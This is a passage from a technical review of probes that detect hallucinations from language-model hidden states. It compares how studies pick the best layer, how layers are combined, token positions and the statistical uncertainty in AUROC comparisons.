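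The nine layers seem to contain mostly the same information. When Sharma and colleagues used one mixture of layers instead of five, the average AUROC fell by just 0.4 points. Much of LOTUS's large lead over HARP therefore probably comes from reading at a better depth, from its token statistics or from its classifier.

Fusing nine layers still requires choosing which nine. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen window, blocks 15 to 23, was not the best of those tested. It scored 89.4 on TruthfulQA, compared with 91.6 for blocks 3 to 11, and 82.5 on TyDiQA, compared with 85.6 for blocks 7 to 15. Both differences are larger than any between LOTUS and the best single layer.

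How researchers divide the answers into training and test sets can matter even more. In these results, all ten answers to a question were in the same set. When Sharma and colleagues instead divided the answers without regard to the question, about 94% of the eligible questions had answers in both sets. LOTUS's AUROC then rose by 2 to 12 points, and ACT-ViT's by 1 to 5. The released code for ACT-ViT and HARP also ignores the question when dividing answers, so published scores for fusion methods can be much higher than a fair test would give.

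### Measuring the change between layers

A detector can also use each layer's update as input. Zhang and colleagues wanted to tell whether an update came mainly from the attention block, and so from the text, or from the feed-forward block, and so from the model's weights.

For one token at one layer, they take the update h_l − h_(l−1) and compute how far it points towards the hidden state of each token in the text. They convert these lengths into shares that add up to 1. They then compare the shares with the attention that the token pays to the same tokens, averaged over all heads, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

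JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2

where *P* and *Q* are the two sets of shares. The divergence is 0 if they are identical. Suppose attention splits 80 to 20 between two earlier tokens. If the update also splits 80 to 20, the score is 0, and if it splits 20 to 80, the score is 0.19. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the update, and a high one as a sign that the feed-forward block did.

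That interpretation is only approximate. An attention block transforms the vectors of other tokens before adding them, so an update that comes entirely from attention may not point towards the original vectors. The score can still help detect errors, even if it doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the two blocks.

The researchers average the scores over all tokens, which leaves one number per layer. Their detector, the ICR Probe, is a small neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters that takes these numbers as input. They tested it on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, using four datasets.

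The ICR Probe's AUROC averaged 0.788 over the twelve combinations, compared with 0.763 for Azaria and Mitchell's network, which is designed to read a single layer. The ICR Probe scored higher on ten of the twelve and lower on two, both on TriviaQA. There it scored 0.768 against the network's 0.823 in Qwen2.5, and 0.733 against 0.765 in Llama-3. The two methods differ in both the number of layers they read and the kind of measurement they use, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two explains the gap in scores.

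Zhang and colleagues also tested each layer's score on its own, without training a classifier. On HaluEval, the AUROC peaked at 0.769 at layer 11. If this result is for Qwen2.5, the model in their accompanying analysis, the full probe's 0.800 is about three points higher. This supports combining layers, but only narrowly, because the single-layer score is one number, whereas an ordinary probe reads thousands from its layer. One number leaves out nearly everything in the layer's hidden state, so other layers have plenty to add.

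Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, uses a simpler measure of change, the cosine distance between successive hidden states:

δ_l = 1 − cos(h_l, h_(l−1))

This distance is 0 if a layer leaves the direction of the hidden state unchanged and 1 if it turns the state by 90 degrees. The detector combines these distances, an attention-based mixture of the hidden states from all layers, and the change in that mixture from one token to the next. A small network turns the result into a risk score for each token, and the detector averages the scores over the answer.

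Badu compares the full detector with the best single layer directly. The figures below are AUROC times 100 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA.

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full detector | 75.5 |
| Distances between layers only | 70.1 |
| Hidden states without the distances | 67.2 |
| Best single layer (24 of 32) | 66.8 |
| Network of matching size on the last layer | 66.4 |
| Full detector with the layers in shuffled order | 58.3 |

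The full detector beats the best single layer by 8.7 points, the largest lead that any of these papers reports. The lead seems to come from the changes between layers, because the hidden states without the distances beat the best layer by only 0.4 points.

The result calls for caution because it covers one model and one dataset, in a single-author preprint that gives no margins of error. The test set was 15% of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. With one answer per question, that is about 120 answers, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 4 points. The preprint's text also reports losses below 3.5 points on other models and datasets, but its table lists a loss of 4.3 points in one setting.

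The shuffling test is also hard to interpret. A detector trained on shuffled layers still has all the hidden states, so it should do about as well as the version without the distances. Its much lower score suggests that Badu shuffled the layers only after training. In that case, the drop shows that the detector relied on the order it learned, but it doesn't show that the order contains extra information about truth.

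The single-layer baseline, which scores 66.8, may be weak. Sharma and colleagues got 89.1 from one layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, though with different answers, labels and classifiers. Fusion has much more room to improve on a score of 66.8 than on 89.1.

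## Why studies disagree about the best layer

The best layer can differ between two studies because truthfulness is actually easiest to read at different depths in their models and texts. It can also differ because the researchers read different tokens, tested different sets of layers or had too few examples to tell neighbouring layers apart. Comparisons that change only one of these factors help to separate the explanations.

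### One method on six models and three datasets

Guo and colleagues made the widest comparison with a fixed method. They mainly wanted to know whether averaging over all layers beats reading a single one. They chose the single layer separately in each of five cross-validation folds, taking the one with the highest SNR on the training data. They did this for six models on three sets of ready-made statements: True-False, HaluEval2 (a successor to HaluEval) and HELM, another dataset for hallucination detection.

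The table gives the relative depth of the layer selected most often across the five folds, counting the first layer as 1. The brackets contain Guo and colleagues' layer number, counted from 0, and the number of different layers selected across the folds.

| Model (number of layers) | HaluEval2 | True-False | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (32) | 0.59 (18; 3) | 0.59 (18; 1) | 0.41 (12; 3) |
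| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 0.91 (28; 2) | 0.69 (21; 2) | 0.44 (13; 1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 0.71 (19; 3) | 0.71 (19; 1) | 0.18 (4; 5) |
| Qwen2.5-14B (48) | 0.75 (35; 3) | 0.94 (44; 3) | 0.96 (45; 4) |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64) | 0.72 (45; 2) | 0.95 (60; 1) | 0.67 (42; 4) |
| Mistral-Small-24B (40) | 1.00 (39; 2) | 0.93 (36; 4) | 0.48 (18; 3) |

The depths range from 0.18 to 1.00, but the lowest is very weak evidence that an early layer is best. It is the depth of layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B on HELM, where a different layer was selected in each of the five folds, so layer 4 was selected only once.

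All five folds chose the same layer in only four cases. Three of these are on True-False, where the chosen layer was at a relative depth of 0.59 for Llama-2-7B, 0.71 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.95 for Qwen2.5-32B. The statements, type of probe and selection rule were the same each time, so the difference most likely comes from the models. The layer chosen for Llama-2-7B lies between Azaria and Mitchell's two best layers on the same dataset, 16 and 20.

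The best layer may be relatively deeper in larger models. On True-False and HELM, the selected layer is relatively deeper in each of the three larger models than in any of the three smaller ones. Mrykhin and Malykh likewise found that the best layers were deepest in the largest of their three Qwen3 models. But HaluEval2 doesn't fit this pattern, because Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, has the second-deepest selected layer.

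The dataset probably matters too. Of the three datasets, HELM has the earliest selected layer in five of the six models. If the dataset made no difference, one of the three would have the earliest layer in at least five models about one time in twenty. This evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming, especially since three of the models are closely related.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected layer is at 0.44, 0.69 or 0.91 of the model's depth, depending on which of the three datasets is used. Two papers can therefore disagree this much about the same model, even with the same method, if they use different datasets. Lee and colleagues' best layer for this model is also at 0.44.

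### Attention heads and the residual stream

These layer choices don't carry over directly to probes on the residual stream, because Guo and colleagues read only the best attention head in each layer. That head's output has 128 dimensions, while the hidden state of Llama-2-7B has 4,096.

If a head in layer 10 adds useful information to the residual stream, a probe on the hidden state after layer 20 may still detect it. But a head's output contains only what that head adds in its own layer. The best head might therefore be in the layer where useful information first reaches the last token, while the best hidden state might come several layers later, after other information has been added.

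The difference matters most for Mistral-Small-24B on HaluEval2, where the selected head is in the last of the 40 layers. An attention block takes its input from the hidden states below it, so this head reads states that the last layer has not yet changed. The result therefore gives little evidence for or against reading the final hidden state.

Guo and colleagues repeated their tests on the residual stream, but only for the average over all layers. They also chose the head and the layer by how well each probe fitted its training data, which favours layers where a probe overfits more. This bias is probably small, because each probe has 128 inputs and at least about 2,400 training examples.

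### Evidence from the question and from the answer

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* suggests one reason why datasets might differ. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of South Carolina and answers "Columbia". A probe could use information about how well "Columbia" fits the question, which reaches the answer through attention. It could also use signs in the answer itself that don't depend on the question. The researchers call the first kind of evidence question-anchored and the second answer-anchored.

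They trained linear probes on the answers that twelve models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, gave to questions from four datasets. They then blocked later tokens from attending to the key words of the question ("South Carolina" and "capital") in every layer up to the probe's layer. If the probe's prediction changed, they classed the answer as question-anchored, and otherwise as answer-anchored. Blocking attention to randomly chosen question words had much less effect.

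This classification guarantees some of the difference between the groups, since a probe can't change its verdict without changing its estimated probability. A separate test is more convincing, in which the researchers replaced the subject of correctly answered questions with one from another question, so that the answer no longer fitted. Probes changed their verdict much more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones.

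Another test removed the question and ran only the answer through the model. The probes' estimates changed a lot for question-anchored answers but hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. This supports the idea that some answers contain their own evidence of whether they are true, although removing the question is similar to the blocking that defined the groups.

Question-anchored answers were also more often correct and tended to be about better-known subjects. The researchers conclude that models rely on the link to the question when they have learned the fact, and on patterns in their own output when they haven't. But the grouping itself could produce some of this result. If blocking the question usually shifts a probe's output towards "false", the labels that change will mostly be ones that started as "true", and most of those answers are correct.

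If the two kinds of evidence are strongest at different depths, a dataset of famous facts would have a different best layer from one of obscure facts. But *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* doesn't report a best layer for each kind. The paper found the contrast between the groups at all layers, so neither kind of evidence seems to occur in only one part of the model. Its experiments also used the models' own answers, whereas Guo and colleagues' three datasets consist of statements.

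Distinguishing the two groups of answers is useful even if the layer stays the same. The researchers trained one probe for each group, and another to estimate which group a new answer belongs to. All three read the layer that had worked best for an ordinary probe. Weighting the two specialised probes by that estimate raised the average AUROC for Llama-3-8B over the four datasets from 0.797 to 0.833. Combining two ordinary probes in the same way gave only 0.809. The gain of 3.7 points is about as large as the gap between the last layer and the best one in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

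### More realistic text

Servedio and colleagues changed the statements but kept the models and the type of probe. They objected to the absurd false sentences in True-False and to some templates being much easier than others. For example, an element's standard state can only be solid, liquid or gas, while a city could be in any of many countries.

The intermediate layers still did better than the final one when the statements were more plausible. Switching to sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself had a much larger effect, moving the best layer from layer 20 to either layer 28 or the final layer. Both tests used the same language model, so the best layer depends on more than the model.

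We can't tell from that comparison which feature of the text matters. OPT-6.7b generated each sentence as the continuation of a true statement, so the generated sentences differ from the templates in wording, context and source. The mismatch with the training data may also matter, since the intermediate layers again did slightly better once Servedio and colleagues removed it.

### Where in the answer the probe reads

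A probe applied to finished answers has to read a particular token as well as a particular layer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) compared several token positions. According to Wang and colleagues, its probes did best at the "exact answer" token, which falls within the few words that answer the question. In "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education", the only such word is "Columbia". The probes did worse at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the reply.

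Orgad and colleagues also found that the middle layers were the most informative, but they tested only every fifth layer from 1 to 31. A study with that spacing can miss the true peak by two layers, enough for its result to differ slightly from that of a study that tests every layer.

Wang and colleagues object that finding the exact answer requires the reference answer, which a detector doesn't have in practice. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* avoids this problem by giving GPT-4o only the question and the model's reply and asking it to extract the answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In a manual check, 96.6% of the extractions were accurate. The remaining drawback is that this method requires an extra call to another model.

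Models usually give their answer in the first sentence, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation that takes less compute. A short program finds the end of that sentence by looking for the first full stop that isn't part of an ellipsis, a decimal number, an abbreviation or an initial, and the probe reads the hidden state there.

The table shows the AUROC averaged over the five question-answering datasets, with the layer selected by Wang and colleagues' own rule at each position.

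| Model | Last token of the answer | End of the first sentence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.7253 | 0.8752 | 0.1499 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7895 | 0.8581 | 0.0686 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7542 | 0.8339 | 0.0797 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.7061 | 0.7860 | 0.0799 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.8531 | 0.8687 | 0.0156 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained nearly ten times as much as Mistral-7B-Instruct. On SQuAD, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.638 to 0.890.

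Wang and colleagues attribute most of this difference to how the two models end their answers. Mistral usually stops soon after its first sentence, so the two positions are close together. Llama often continues until it reaches the 30-token limit. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station is in, it generated "The Ozark Mountains" and then repeated itself until the limit cut it off after "of". A probe on the last token classifies the answer from the hidden state at that "of". Other replies changed subject or contradicted their first sentence.

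Detectors that don't use hidden states also improved. The AUROC of output entropy rose from 0.582 on Llama's full answers to 0.764 on their first sentences. The extra text therefore interferes with several kinds of evidence, not just hidden states.

The choice of token can make two models look more different than they are. Mistral's average AUROC is almost 13 points higher than Llama's at the last token, but slightly lower at the end of the first sentence. Wang and colleagues also plotted AUROC against layer, and the two models' curves were noticeably more alike at the end of the first sentence than at the last token. Some of the apparent difference between the models' best layers therefore came from Llama's longer answers.

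The best layer may also be later for a later token, because attention must first copy the information there, as in the Canberra example. If the hidden state at "Columbia" first shows at layer 14 that the answer fits the question, a later token can receive this information only in layer 15 or above.

Researchers can avoid the problem of long replies by reading the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. But that state is the same for every answer the model gives to that prompt, so a probe can't use it to distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

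### How large a difference between layers has to be

Even with the same model, texts and token, two layers' scores can be too close to rank the layers. With 250 false and 250 true items, there are 62,500 pairs to compare, but they provide less evidence than 62,500 independent comparisons would. Each item appears in 250 pairs, so one unusual item affects many of them.

A standard approximation for the resulting error is

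SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_F − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_T − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_F × n_T)

where *A* is the AUROC, and n_F and n_T are the numbers of false and true items. Q₁ is the chance that two random false items both look more suspect than one random true item. Q₂ is the chance that one random false item looks more suspect than two random true ones. A common estimate for Q₁ is A/(2 − A), and for Q₂ it is 2A²/(1 + A).

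For an AUROC of 0.80, these give 0.667 and 0.711. With 250 items of each kind,

SE² = [0.16 + 249 × 0.0267 + 249 × 0.0711] / 62,500 = 0.00039

so the standard error is about 0.02. An interval of two standard errors either way runs from 0.76 to 0.84, which is wider than most of the gaps between layers that researchers discuss.

Comparing layers on the same items is more precise, because a test set that happens to be easy raises the scores of both. The standard error of the difference between two layers with similar scores is

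SE of difference = SE × √(2(1 − r))

where *r* is the correlation between the two layers' sampling errors. On separate sets of items, *r* is 0 and the standard error is 0.028, so a lead of two points means nothing. On the same items, *r* might be 0.9, which gives 0.009. The same lead is then a little over two standard errors and probably real, provided that the researchers chose the two layers in advance. If they picked the winner from 32 layers after seeing the scores, they need a larger lead.

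Most papers report AUROC for each layer but not *r*, so readers can't calculate how certain the ranking is. Researchers could easily estimate this by resampling the test items many times and counting how often each layer has the highest AUROC.

### Winners that change from run to run

Larger test sets don't always identify a single best layer. Wang and colleagues compared seven neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 answers to TriviaQA questions. The AUROCs were all between 0.847 and 0.856, and those of the middle five layers were within 0.003 of each other. Each score has a standard error of about 0.004. The seven layers make up more than a fifth of the model, so two careful studies could easily report best layers that are several layers apart.

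On SQuAD, the scores at the same seven layers varied much more, from 0.782 to 0.858, but didn't form a clear peak. The two highest scores differed by only 0.0016 and came from layers three apart, with lower scores in between. Training noise is the likely cause, as on PsiLoQA, and the standard error above doesn't include it.

Servedio and colleagues' repeat of Azaria and Mitchell's experiments shows how much training noise can affect which layer scores best. Both teams tested probes on the same 245 sentences from OPT-6.7b. In the original runs, layer 28 scored 0.7614 and the final layer scored 0.7587. In the repeat, the final layer scored higher, at 0.7720 compared with 0.7686 for layer 28. The best layer for Llama-2-7B on the chemical elements topic changed even more, from layer 20 to the final layer. The scores for that topic were all between 67% and 71%, so neither result establishes a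 best layer.

The layer choices in the HalluTracer study are unstable for similar reasons. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the five folds yielded 2.6 different layers on average, about the same number as five random draws from three equally good layers would produce. But any two folds share three quarters of their training examples, which makes them more likely to agree, so more than three layers may be practically tied in a typical case.

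The overlap also weakens the evidence from the four unanimous cases. Still, on True-False, the selected layer was 60 of 64 in every fold for Qwen2.5-32B and 18 of 32 in every fold for Llama-2-7B. Random selection among nearly tied layers would be unlikely to produce both results, so the best layer probably differs between the two models.

### A detector that hardly depends on the layer

*HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) presents a hallucination detector and reports that its performance barely depends on which layer it reads. The detector takes hidden states from one layer for important tokens in the prompt and in the model's answer, then measures how strongly the two sets depend on each other. A low value suggests that the answer has little connection to the prompt, so the detector flags it as a hallucination.

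HIDE measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which compares how two quantities occur together with how they would if they were unrelated. With a suitable measure of similarity, the criterion is zero only if the two are independent, whereas an ordinary correlation can be zero even when they have a curved relationship.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested HIDE on six models and four question-answering datasets. On average, its AUROC was about 29% higher in relative terms than that of the best competing method that needs no training and only one answer. The useful signal it detects seems to be available over a wide range of depths.

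HIDE's stability across layers doesn't contradict the 12-point gap that Azaria and Mitchell found between the middle and final layers of Llama-2-7B, because a trained probe can still depend strongly on the layer. If one layer separates true from false along a particular direction, a probe can learn that direction, but HIDE can't favour it because it has no trained weights and computes only a single measure of dependence. HIDE also uses many tokens, so one poorly chosen position affects its result less.

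### What experiments have shown and what remains inference

Experiments have shown that the following can change which layer looks best, or by how much:

- **The model.** With the same statements and method, the folds agreed on clearly different depths for three models, although only for attention heads.
- **The text.** Probes for OPT-6.7b did best at a later layer on generated sentences than on template statements.
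- **The token position.** Reading at the end of the first sentence brought the layer curves of Llama and Mistral closer together.
- **Noise.** Repeating the training was enough to change the winner where layers had similar scores.
- **The penalty on large weights.** In Lee and colleagues' tests, a stronger penalty narrowed the final layer's deficit in AUROC but did not remove it.

Other explanations are still inferences. Question-anchored and answer-anchored evidence may peak at different depths, which would fit what researchers know, but none of these studies measured this. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* already sorts the answers into two groups, so training separate probes for each group at every layer would test the idea directly.

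The evidence that larger models have a later best layer comes from a handful of models that also differ in other ways. A better test would use several sizes from one family, with the same texts, token position and penalty, and report how often each layer scores highest when the test items are resampled. Repeating the test at several positions in the same answers could also show whether the best layer is later for later tokens.

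## How much combining layers adds to the best single layer

Combining layers helps only if their probes make partly different mistakes. If two probes misjudge the same texts by the same amount, averaging their scores corrects none of those errors. The gain also depends on how similar the layers are in accuracy, because combining a good layer with a poor one can give worse results than using the good layer alone.

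### The arithmetic of two layers

Scale each layer's scores so that their standard deviation is 1 among the true texts and also among the false ones. The gap between the two average scores is then the layer's SNR. Let *a* and *b* be the SNRs of two layers, and let *r* be the correlation between their scores among texts with the same label. The average of the two scores has a gap of (a + b)/2 and a variance of (1 + r)/2, hence

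SNR of the average = (a + b) / √(2(1 + r))

If two layers each have an SNR of 1.5 and their correlation is 0.5, averaging them gives an SNR of 3/√3, or 1.73. This raises the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.89. If the layers have SNRs of 2 and 1 with the same correlation, averaging them also gives an SNR of 1.73. That is lower than the better layer's SNR of 2, so the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.89.

The average beats the better layer only if

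b/a > √(2(1 + r)) − 1

When two layers' scores are scaled to have equal noise, averaging them beats using the better layer alone only if the weaker layer's signal-to-noise ratio is close enough to the better layer's. If the noise in the two layers has a correlation of 0.5, the weaker layer needs at least 73% of the better layer's ratio, and this threshold rises to 95% at a correlation of 0.9.

Unequal weights can avoid the loss. The best weights are proportional to a − rb for the first layer and b − ra for the second. For the layers with SNRs of 2 and 1, this gives 1.5 and 0, so it is best to leave out the weaker layer. If the correlation between their noise were 0.9 instead, the weights would be 1.1 and −0.8. Subtracting the weaker layer would then cancel much of their shared noise and raise the SNR to 2.71, whereas plain averaging would lower it to 1.54.

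For *m* equally good layers, each with SNR *s* and the same correlation between every pair, the average has an SNR of

s / √(r + (1 − r)/m)

With *s* at 1.5 and *r* at 0.5, eight layers give 2.00 and 32 layers give 2.09. Adding more layers can't raise the value above 2.12, because averaging doesn't remove the noise that all the layers share.

### One layer, all layers and fitted weights

Guo and colleagues' detector, HalluTracer, reads one attention head per layer at the last token of the prompt. For each layer, they train a logistic probe on every head and keep the one with the highest AUROC on the training data. The probe's logit is w · h + b, before the logistic function converts it to a probability. They repeat this on three random resamples of the training data and average the logits. HalluTracer's score, the depth mean, is the plain average of these logits over all layers. A final logistic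 function turns the score into a probability without changing the order of the texts, so it doesn't affect AUROC.

Guo and colleagues compared this score with two alternatives that use the same probes. The first uses only the layer with the highest SNR on the training data. The second gives each layer its own weight, fitted with Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for maximizing SNR. The table shows AUROC times 100, averaged over six models.

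| Dataset | One selected layer | Depth mean | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 81.33 | 83.13 | 83.06 |
| True-False | 96.71 | 97.50 | 97.46 |
| HELM | 84.44 | 88.45 | 88.33 |
| All 18 conditions | 87.49 | 89.69 | 89.62 |

The depth mean beat the selected layer in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.55 to 5.15 points. Its SNR was 11% higher on average. The fitted weights did about as well as the depth mean, always scoring within 0.72 points of it.

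Guo and colleagues also averaged smaller sets of layers in three of the models. On all three datasets, AUROC rose as they averaged more evenly spaced layers, from two to eight, and averaging all layers did at least as well as averaging eight. Averaging only the lower half or only the upper half did worse than averaging all layers. The formula for *m* layers predicts this pattern.

HELM gained far more than the other datasets. An appendix to the HalluTracer paper helps explain why by splitting the variation in scores into a part shared by all layers and a part specific to each layer. For Qwen2.5-7B on HELM, the published figures imply that the shared variance is about 1.3 times the layer-specific variance, which makes the correlation between two layers 1.3/2.3, or 0.57. Across the six models, the same calculation gives correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 on HELM, 0.55 to 0.65 on HaluEval2 and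 0.35 to 0.5 on True-False. These correlations are approximate because the calculation assumes that every layer varies by the same amount.

True-False gained least from averaging, although correlation alone would favour it. Its layers are very unequal. A straight line fitted to the true–false gap across the layers changes from bottom to top by 109% to 198% of the average gap, compared with 10% to 20% on HELM and 50% to 95% on HaluEval2. This is a partial check, because a straight line would miss a gap that rises and then falls. Still, HELM, which has the most evenly matched layers by this measure, gained the most, as the two-layer formula would suggest.

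These 18 comparisons all use ready-made statements. On TruthfulQA, where the models wrote their own answers, HalluTracer had the highest AUROC of the tested methods in five of the six models. But Guo and colleagues did not compare the depth mean with a selected layer on that task, so the gain from averaging is unknown.

### Why better weights add so little

Guo and colleagues derive an exact formula for how much the best possible weights could add to the depth mean. Let *R* be the SNR with the best weights, divided by the SNR of the depth mean. Then

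R² = χ² + (1 − t)² / (1 − θ)

The formula separates the average of the layer scores from the differences between layers:

- χ is the SNR of the best detector that uses only the differences, divided by the SNR of the depth mean.
- θ is the share of the depth mean's variance, among texts with the same label, that a linear formula can predict from the differences.
- *t* is the share of the depth mean's true–false gap that the same linear formula reproduces.

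Suppose a researcher predicts the depth mean from the differences and subtracts the prediction. The remainder keeps 1 − t of the gap and 1 − θ of the variance, so the last term of the formula is the remainder's squared SNR divided by the depth mean's. The remainder is uncorrelated with the differences, and the squared SNRs of uncorrelated scores add when the weights are optimal.

The two layers with SNRs of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 give a simple check. Their difference has a gap of 1 and a variance of 1, and their average has an SNR of √3, so χ² is 1/3. The average and the difference of two scores with equal variance are uncorrelated, so θ and *t* are both 0. R² is therefore 4/3, and the best linear combination has an SNR of √3 × √(4/3) = 2, the same as the better layer alone.

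For Llama-2-7B on HELM, the training data give χ = 0.573, θ = 0.357 and t = 0.301. Then

R² = 0.33 + 0.76 = 1.09

and *R* is about 1.04. The differences between layers separate true from false fairly well on their own, with 57% of the depth mean's SNR, yet the best weights add only 4% to it. If *t* were 0, a researcher could use the differences to cancel over a third of the depth mean's variance without touching its gap, and *R* would be 1.37. In the actual data, subtracting the prediction also removes 30% of the gap. Much of the evidence in the differences is already in the average.

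The other conditions look similar. χ ranges from 0.56 to 1.09, so in some cases the differences alone do as well as the depth mean, but *R* stays between 1.02 and 1.12. With *t* set to 0, *R* would be between 1.33 and 4.93. These values come from the training data and are too optimistic. On held-out data, fitted weights gave an SNR between 3% lower and 9% higher than that of the depth mean.

A real gain in SNR does not always raise AUROC. On True-False, the fitted weights had higher SNR in all six models but higher AUROC in only two. Fisher's method maximises SNR, and the bell-curve formula that links SNR to AUROC is least accurate on that dataset.

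Guo and colleagues also tried more flexible ways to use the layer scores. Adding statistics such as the slope and range of the scores across depth improved AUROC by at most 0.6 points. A classifier given every layer's score, all the changes between neighbouring layers and six summary statistics was sometimes one point worse than the depth mean. Replacing the mean with the median changed little.

### Fitting weights with few examples

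Fitting weights requires estimating the variance of each layer and the covariance of each pair of layers, whereas the depth mean requires no such estimates. There are 528 variances and covariances for 32 layers, and 2,080 for the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B.

Errors in these estimates matter most when layers are highly correlated. If two layers both have a true SNR of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.95, equal weights are best and give an SNR of 1.52. In a small sample, however, the layers might show gaps of 1.6 and 1.4. Even with the correct correlation, the fitted weights then become 0.27 and −0.12, so the detector subtracts a layer that it should add. Its SNR appears to be 1.65 on the training data but is only 1.40 on new texts, which is worse than either layer alone.

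To measure this effect, Guo and colleagues fitted the weights on smaller and smaller parts of the training data and left the probes unchanged. With one sixteenth of the data, the fitted weights scored below the depth mean in all 18 conditions, by 0.2 to 9.2 points. The largest loss was for Qwen2.5-32B on HELM, where they estimated the 2,080 values from only about 75 examples of the rarer label.

Shrinkage largely solves this problem by blending the estimated covariances with a simpler pattern in which all layers vary equally and independently. Full shrinkage makes each layer's weight proportional to its true–false gap, so correlations between layers no longer affect the weights. At the best shrinkage strength, the fitted weights did slightly better than the depth mean, which weights all layers equally, in every condition, even with one sixteenth of the data. The gain was at most 0.58 points,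 or 0.79 with all the data. Both figures are a little too high because Guo and colleagues chose the shrinkage strength by its held-out score.

The experiment only partly reproduces a shortage of labels, since the probes still learned from all the training data. With few labels, the probes would also get worse.

### Averaging only the best layers

In a method called LayerMix, Lee and colleagues score every layer by five-fold cross-validation within the training data and keep the five with the highest AUROC. They then train a probe on the full hidden state at each of these layers and average the five probabilities. The table gives AUROC on their paired true and false texts, averaged over three models.

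| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer in hindsight | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| All layers, equal weights | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| CLAP | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 0.928 |

LayerMix beat the best single layer chosen in hindsight by only 0.002, and the lead was statistically significant in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. LayerMix at least matched the best layer in 72 of 75 cases, but its average lead was again about 0.002 and its largest was 0.008. Its main benefit is that it reaches this accuracy without anyone having to identify the best layer in advance.

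The number of layers combined hardly affects the mean AUROC, which was 0.952 with three layers, 0.953 with seven and 0.952 with ten. The five chosen layers are usually neighbours, whose hidden states differ only by what a few layers have added, so their probes probably make very similar mistakes. However, selecting five layers for diversity didn't help. That version scored 0.944, the same as averaging all the layers.

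Averaging all layers lowered AUROC by 0.024 on TruthfulQA compared with the best layer, but raised it by 0.004 on FaithDial. The two-layer arithmetic can explain this difference, because equal weights mix in layers that are much weaker relative to the best layer on TruthfulQA than on FaithDial. On TruthfulQA, a probe one quarter of the way up the model has an AUROC of 0.855, which corresponds to about 68% of the best layer's SNR, compared with 89% on FaithDial.

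CLAP, the attention-based method of Suresh and colleagues, did worse here than both a simple average of all layers and a linear probe on the middle layer, which scored 0.941. But Lee and colleagues tested CLAP with three-fold cross-validation and the other methods with five-fold, so CLAP trained on two thirds of the data and the others on four fifths. Suresh and colleagues also designed CLAP for answers that a model writes itself. The result shows that attention across layers is unnecessary for paired texts, but it is weaker evidence about model-written answers.

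Concatenating hidden states did even worse. Lee and colleagues trained one logistic regression on the concatenated hidden states from one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way up the model. Its AUROC was 0.870, while each of those layers alone scored between 0.910 and 0.941. The classifier could in principle have given two of the layers zero weight and matched the third. Tripling the number of weights makes overfitting more likely, but the penalty on large weights was as strong as for single layers, so the size of the drop is surprising. The result needs to be replicated before it counts heavily against concatenation.

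### Results from other tasks

In an early comparison, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) found little gain from combining layers, even with learned weights. Llama-2-13B summarised news articles, replied in conversations using a given fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Annotators marked every span of text that the source did not support. The researchers trained two probes per layer, one for the attention block and one for the feed-forward block, and combined the predictions of all the probes in a logistic regression.

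CH-Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement from combining probes from different layers, compared with the best single probe chosen on validation data. The F1 score for detecting unsupported responses rose from 0.73 to 0.75 on summaries, from 0.93 to 0.94 on conversations and from 0.89 to 0.90 on restaurants. They conclude that they have no evidence that different layers detect different kinds of hallucination.

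A small gain from combining layers is still plausible. Their tables compare the best single probe with the combination twelve times, including on marked spans and with probes trained on artificial errors, and the combination scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher each time. These comparisons share data, so they are far from independent, but the difference is in the same direction as in LayerMix.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tests combinations on a different task, choosing the correct answer from several candidates. Its detector passes each question and candidate through the language model and picks the candidate with the highest score. The detector has three parts:

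- The first part reads the change from each layer to the next, at every token and every layer.
- The second reads the answer's last token at six layers and assigns it to one of 128 learned regions.
- The third keeps the direction of the hidden states at the same six layers, for every token of the answer.

Average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks was 75.6% when the last two parts read six layers from the middle third of the model, 74.0% when they read all 32 layers, 69.5% with late layers and 63.7% with early ones. On factual tests, such as telling a correct text from a copy with one fact changed, reading all layers gave the best average, 63.7%.

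The 1.6-point lead on reasoning is modest, since the same detector's averages vary by up to about a point when only the random seed changes. The comparison shows that adding early and late hidden states can hurt, but it doesn't show that six layers contain all the useful evidence, because the first part of the detector reads every layer in all of these versions. The factual tests gave a different result, so the reasoning result may not hold for truthfulness in general.

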